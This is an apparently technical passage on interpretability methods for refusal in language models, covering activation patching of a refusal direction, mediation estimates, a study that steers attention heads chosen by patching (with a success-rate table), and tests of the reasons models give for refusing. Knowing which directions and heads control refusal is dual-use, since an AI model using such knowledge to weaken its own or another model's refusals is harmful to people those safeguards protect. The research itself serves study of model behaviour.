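Activation patching copies part of the model's state from one run into another. To patch a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and a matched harmless one, then gives the harmless run the harmful run's component along the direction:

$$x' = x_{\text{harmless}} + \hat r\hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{harmful}} - x_{\text{harmless}})$$

Unlike activation addition, this has no coefficient to tune. The dose is the difference that the two prompts produce by themselves.

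Mediation analysis uses activation patching to estimate how much of an effect passes through part of the model. Suppose the refusal margin is −4 on the harmless prompt and +4 on the harmful one, a total effect of 8. If patching the harmful run's value along the direction into the harmless run raises the margin to +2, the effect through the direction is 6. The reverse patch, which gives the harmful run the harmless value, might lower the margin from +4 to −1, an effect of 5. The two estimates can differ because later layers are nonlinear, so a study should report both.

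Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, applied patching to whole attention heads. Their refusal prompts came in pairs that differed in one word, such as instructions to plant a flower or a bomb. For each head, they ran the model on the harmless prompt, replaced the head's output $z$ with its output on the harmful prompt, and computed

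$$\log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid \text{patched run}) - \log \pi(\text{helpful reply} \mid \text{patched run})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of a complete reply. This captures more of a refusal than its first token does. The score isn't zero for a head that has no effect, because the unpatched run already favors one of the replies. That baseline is the same for every head, so it doesn't change their ranking, but a researcher who wants the size of an effect has to subtract it.

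The group then steered the highest-ranked heads by adding the difference between their average outputs on the two kinds of prompts. For comparison, they also steered heads chosen at random and heads chosen by how well a linear probe could read the concept from them. A steered reply counted as a success only if the judge model strongly agreed that it was more hesitant than the original and rated it fluent and relevant. The table gives the average success rate for refusal over 120 combinations of steering strength and share of heads steered.

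| Heads chosen by | Qwen1.5-14B | OLMo-2 13B | SOLAR 10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 46% | 55% | 24% |
| Linear probe | 20% | 58% | 14% |
| Chance | 25% | 28% | 13% |

Patching beat chance in all three models, so it found heads that influence refusals more than most heads do. In OLMo, the probe did slightly better than patching, even though it measures only what a head's output contains.

The Qwen results also show that a successful intervention can reveal little about how the model normally refuses. When the group steered 5% of the heads at six times the basic strength, steering heads chosen by patching succeeded on 90% of prompts, and steering random heads succeeded on 12%. But random heads reached 94% when the group steered 10% of the heads at eight times the basic strength, as did steering every head at the basic strength. A 94% success rate for one set of heads is therefore no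 reason, on its own, to think that Qwen normally refuses through those heads.

Patching can mislead even at a natural dose. If the prompts differ in topic as well as in harm, as "flower" and "bomb" do, a head that only carries the topic could rank highly. A patch also combines one component's activation from the harmful run with the rest from the harmless run, and this combination may never occur normally.

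The earlier example, where later layers compute a margin of $2a + b$, also illustrates a third problem. Suppose the activation is $(0,0,0)$ on the harmless prompt and $(3,0,4)$ on the harmful one. The margin rises by 6, entirely because $a$ changes. Coordinate $c$ also changes but doesn't affect the margin, and $b$, which does affect it, stays at 0.

Patching the direction $\hat r = (0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which the two prompts differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, adds $(0,2,2)$ to the harmless run and raises the margin by 2. The direction seems to carry a third of the effect, although none of the effect normally passes through it. The patch turns a change in $c$, which doesn't affect later layers, into a change in $b$, which does. Ablating $\hat r$ on the harmful prompt also lowers the margin by 2, and the position along $\hat r$ separates the two prompts perfectly, so ablation, natural variation and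 patching all support the wrong conclusion that the direction carries part of the effect.

Patching $b$ and $c$ together would expose the mistake, because it adds $(0,0,4)$ to the harmless run and the margin doesn't move. In a real model, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, but a researcher can split the direction into a part that affects the output and a remainder, much as Gao and colleagues did with their letter directions. If the part that affects the output hardly varies between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, the patch probably created a signal that the model doesn't normally produce.

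### Predicting the stated reason for a refusal

Two vectors can raise the refusal rate by the same amount and still lead the model to give different reasons for refusing. A researcher who claims that a vector represents a particular concept can therefore predict the reason as well as the rate, and most rival explanations wouldn't make the same prediction.

Among the eleven vectors of Joad and colleagues, those from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human. Vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and vectors from safety datasets produced warnings about harm or illegality.

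*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* isolated the difference between the two types of refusal by splitting each type's direction into a shared part and a type-specific part. In the final layer, the shared part favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The contrast between the two directions favored words such as "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. In the paper's example replies to one matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge-specific part led the model to cite what it didn't know, and adding the safety-specific part led it to cite safety.

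The paper describes the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. Its evidence for this order is that the two types separate along the knowledge-specific direction only in the last layers. However, the measure isn't corrected for activation norm, which often grows with depth. If it does here, a late separation will look sharper than it is.

Examples can show that a change in the stated reason is possible, but not how often it happens. A stronger test would specify the predicted reason for each vector in advance and have people label the replies without knowing which vector produced them. With eleven vectors, random guessing would identify the right vector about 9% of the time. Steering with random and shuffled directions strong enough to cause refusals would show which reasons appear by default.

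A correct prediction could still result from the vector's effect on word choice. A vector that makes "privacy" more likely will produce refusals that mention privacy, whatever led the model to refuse. The model may also add the stated reason after it has begun to refuse, as with the yoga reply in the 2024 experiment.

Researchers can test whether the stated reason affects the refusal by removing the obstacle the model names, while keeping the vector active at the same strength. If the steered model declines a question because it lacks a document, the next prompt could include the document. If it declines because a request invades someone's privacy, the next prompt could say that the information is the user's own. If the reason matters, removing the obstacle that matches the vector should make the model more likely to answer, and removing the other obstacle should have a much smaller effect.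 There would be no reason to expect this difference if the vector only changed the wording of refusals.
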